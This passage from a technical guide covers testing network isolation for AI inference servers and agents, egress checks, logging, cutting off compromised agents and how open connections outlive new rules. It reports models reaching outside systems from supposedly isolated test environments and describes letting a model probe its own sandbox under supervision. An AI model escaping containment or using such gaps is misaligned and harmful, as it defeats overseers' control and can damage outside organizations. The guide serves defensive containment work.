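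This kind of analysis can find an open path before anyone uses it. According to an answer on AWS's support forum, *aws reachability analyzer says this path works but in reality it fails*, Reachability Analyzer reports success even if no program is listening at the destination. That is inconvenient for someone fixing an outage but useful for a security test, because the path will still be open if a developer later starts a program there.

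The AWS tools also have large gaps. Both cover only IPv4. Reachability Analyzer cannot evaluate firewall rules based on lists of domain names, which are common for agents. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), Network Access Analyzer ignores all network firewall rules and does not report paths through other accounts. It also returns only a representative set of findings, so fixing all of them does not close every path.

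Live probes test what the equipment does, including any failure to enforce a correct rule, but they can also miss paths. Google Cloud's testing service combines configuration analysis with probes, and according to its *Connectivity Tests overview*, each probe goes to a random server when several sit behind a load balancer. If one of ten servers lacks its firewall rule, a single attempt at a forbidden connection would miss the faulty server 90% of the time, and 20 attempts would all miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Testing each server by its own address avoids this problem.

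| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule analysis | Whether the written configuration allows a path, including one nobody has used | Rules that the equipment does not enforce, features the tool does not support, networks outside the cloud |
| Live probe | Whether a packet gets through now | Ports, routes and servers that the tester did not try |
| Flow logs | Which connections took place | Open paths that nobody has used yet |

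When analysis and probes disagree, one may be out of date. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Connectivity Tests* lists a delay of 20 to 120 seconds before the analysis includes a change, and up to 15 minutes for Kubernetes resources. If they still disagree after that, the operator should rely on the probe result for current traffic and keep looking for the cause of the disagreement.

General security scanners are a poor substitute for either method. Bufalino and colleagues compared their program with 11 existing tools, none of which could find an open port that the configuration did not declare.

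### Verifying isolation in a contractor's environment

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models had reached outside systems from test environments meant to be isolated, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). An isolated environment therefore needs its own negative tests, whoever built it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped, and that vendors' environments need the same monitoring and hardening as its own.

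Anthropic later found a fourth case. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that it dated from January but went undiscovered until August, and that the same outside partner had built all four environments. Testing the restrictions before each run would probably have taken much less work than searching the transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. It now asks outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests with no internet access by default, allow only a connection to the model's own API, and check this setup before every evaluation. A customer could put the same requirements in any contract and add a right to see the raw test results or run the tests itself.

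One useful test checks whether traffic from the environment can reach a server that the operator controls on the public internet. From inside the environment, the tester tries to connect to the server by hostname and by IP address, over both TCP and UDP, and then looks up a unique name in a domain that the operator also controls. The tester must check the logs of the server and the domain's name server, because a packet can get out even if the reply never gets back. In that case, the tester would see a timeout and could conclude that the restrictions worked, even though data had left.

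Anthropic also recommends having the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape under close supervision. It advises doing this without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. The model could find flaws that a fixed list of probes would miss. But a more capable model might escape where this one failed, so the operator should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

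### Records to keep and signs of failure

For each test, the operator should record the time, source, destination, port, expected result, actual result and version of the rules. Incident investigators will also need flow logs, DNS queries, the gateway's request log, and a history of changes to rules and credentials. All the machines need accurate clocks so investigators can put the events in order. The operator should store the test results with the other protected logs.

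A blocked connection may not be recorded unless the operator has set up logging. The standard Kubernetes policy format, for example, has no logging option, so whether blocked connections are logged depends on the network plugin. Operators can easily check by attempting a forbidden connection and looking for it in the logs.

The clearest warning sign is an attempt to connect to an unexpected destination. If an inference server that normally contacts only the model store and the monitoring system tries to reach an address in another country, someone should investigate, even if the firewall blocked the attempt. An agent's destinations vary more, so the operator should compare them with the task the agent was doing.

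A rule may never match any traffic because nobody needs it, because a broader rule above it catches the traffic first, or because it refers to something that no longer exists. AWS, for example, does not automatically remove a security group rule when someone deletes the group it refers to. A "deny" rule with no matches is harder to interpret, because the forbidden traffic might be absent or taking another route. The operator can test a rule by sending one packet that should match it and checking whether the rule's counter rises.

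Exceptions need a similar check. A spreadsheet may list a supplier's access as having ended in June while the firewall still permits it. The operator should compare the spreadsheet with the firewall rules and then try the expired connection. The operator should also investigate any match on an expired exception in the flow logs, because it shows that somebody is still using the access.

Traffic that bypasses the gateway appears in the inference server's log but not in the gateway's. Suppose the server handled 10,400 requests yesterday and the gateway forwarded 10,000. Health checks or an administrator's commands might account for the other 400, but any request that came from a machine other than the gateway or the server itself took a route that should be closed. For a hosted model, the operator can compare the gateway's log with the provider's usage records instead.

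### Cutting off a compromised agent

When an agent or server appears to be under an attacker's control, the operator should act in this order:

1. **Revoke its identities.** This covers certificates, tokens, API keys and cloud roles, including those of any sub-agents. The operator must also stop the issuing system from renewing them. Revocation comes first because a thief can use a copied key from a machine that the company's firewalls do not control.
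2. **Block its outbound traffic.** The block should cover DNS and IPv6 as well as ordinary connections. If logs travel over the network, the operator can leave open one narrow path to the log collector.
3. **End its existing connections.** Doing this before the block would achieve little, because most software reconnects within seconds.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator copies the machine's memory and disk, saves logs before they expire, and notes when each step took place. Restarting a server erases its memory, and deleting a container usually deletes the files inside it, so isolated machines should stay on until someone has made the copies.

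These steps do not cancel work that the agent has already handed to another system. If it submitted a payment or scheduled a job, someone has to stop that separately.

The operator should write the exact commands for cutting off access in advance and decide who may run them at any hour without asking for permission. Dehghantanha's survey proposes "Time-to-Contain" as one measure of an agent system's security, and a drill is a good way to measure it. Timing should stop when the last connection closes, which may be long after someone changes the firewall rule.

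### Why a new rule may leave a connection open

Firewalls that track open connections often check the rules only when a connection begins. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that changing a rule does not immediately interrupt tracked connections, which last until they time out. By default, an idle TCP connection times out after five days (432,000 seconds) on most machine types and after 350 seconds on the newest. Neither limit ends a connection that keeps sending data.

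As an exception, AWS generally does not track connections on a port that the rules open to and from every address, so removing the rule cuts them off at once. Removing a rule can therefore stop traffic on a wide-open machine but leave it running on a carefully restricted one.

Whether a changed rule affects connections that are already open depends on the product. On Azure, Microsoft applies changed rules only to new connections. Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* says that inbound changes affect existing connections immediately but outbound changes do not. In Kubernetes, the behavior depends on the network plugin. An operator has to test this on the equipment in use by opening a long-lived connection, adding the blocking rule and checking whether data still flows.

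Certificates have the same weakness. HAProxy, which makes load balancing software, notes that most load balancers check a client's certificate only when the client first connects. Someone already connected with a stolen certificate can stay connected after the owner revokes it.

Suppose a hijacked agent sends its traffic through an outbound proxy and identifies itself with a certificate issued at 13:40 and valid for one hour. The proxy downloads the list of revoked certificates every ten minutes and closes any connection after two hours. The network plugin takes a minute to apply a new policy.

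| Time | Event | New connections | Stream opened at 13:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | The agent starts a long streamed session | Allowed | Open |
| 14:00 | The operator revokes the certificate | Still allowed | Open |
| 14:02 | The operator submits a policy that blocks outbound traffic | Still allowed | Open |
| 14:03 | The plugin applies the policy | Blocked | Open |
| 14:08 | The proxy downloads the new revocation list | Blocked by both controls | Open |
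| 14:40 | The certificate expires | Blocked by both controls | Open |
| 15:50 | The proxy's two-hour limit ends the session | Blocked by both controls | Closed |

If the operator closes the stream at 14:04, it ends 106 minutes sooner. At one megabyte a second, about 6.4 gigabytes more would have leaked in that time. A certificate with a shorter lifetime would not have helped with this stream, although it would limit how long a thief could open new ones.

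The operator can end the stream by closing it on the proxy, or by deleting its entry from the firewall's table so that the next packet has to pass the new rules. On Amazon's cloud, the operator can also use a network ACL, which is a set of rules for a whole subnet. It doesn't track connections, so a block in either direction breaks existing ones. Like a subnet firewall, it doesn't affect traffic within the subnet, and it can disconnect healthy machines along with the compromised one. Restarting a shared proxy can also disconnect healthy machines, which is one more reason to give high-risk agents a separate proxy and subnet.

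### If the controller fails

The operator also has to decide what happens when the system that authorises callers stops responding. A control that "fails closed" blocks callers it cannot check, while one that "fails open" lets them in.

Failing open gives an attacker a reason to crash the controller. It can also hide a fault for a long time, because everything appears to work. Confluent, a data-streaming provider, says its older check for revoked certificates failed open when the revocation list and the client's certificate came from different issuers. It strongly advises customers to move to the version that fails closed.

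If the system fails closed, a controller outage locks out everyone who relies on the controller for access, possibly including the staff who need to repair it. For a hospital's assistant, that could do more harm than allowing a few unchecked requests. The administrators' separate route should work without the controller so that they can still get in during an outage, and it should raise an alarm whenever someone uses it.

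Firewalls can keep enforcing the last valid rules, because the list of 11 permitted flows changes slowly. For people and agents, whether access should fail open or closed depends on the stakes, as it does with an SDP controller. Access that lets someone administer servers or move money should fail closed, like access to the weights.

Whatever the operator chooses, the emergency block must work while the controller is down. A tester can check this in a drill by switching the controller off and repeating all 56 connections. The 45 forbidden ones should still fail. The tester should then try to cut off one agent.

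### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor should ask to see test results, since a diagram or written policy describes only what the operator intended. Choosing a few tests without warning and watching someone run them also helps.

| What to establish | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The operator knows what outsiders can reach | A dated external scan of all ports and known hostnames, over IPv4 and IPv6, with an owner for each service found |
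| The rules between components hold | Results for all 56 connections over both IP versions, run from the components themselves and later than the last rule change, with a control for each blocked port |
| Callers cannot bypass the gateway | Failed connections to the inference server from an office laptop, a VPN client and every other segment except the administrators'; matching request counts from the gateway and the server |
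| Agents can reach only approved destinations | Failed attempts from the agent's own account to reach an unlisted site, an internal address and an unlisted DNS name, with the logs from the far end |
| A contractor's isolated environment is isolated | The same outbound tests, dated before the latest run, with raw results or a witness from the customer |
| Exceptions end when they should | A list with owners and expiry dates, the matching firewall rules, and a failed attempt to use an expired exception |
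| Logs would reveal a violation | The record of a forbidden test connection, the alert it caused, and a failed attempt to delete that record from an agent's account |
| The operator can cut off an agent quickly | A timed drill that shows when new connections failed, when an existing stream closed and what evidence survived |
| A failed controller does not open the network | Results of the 45 forbidden tests with the controller off, and a successful emergency block under the same conditions |
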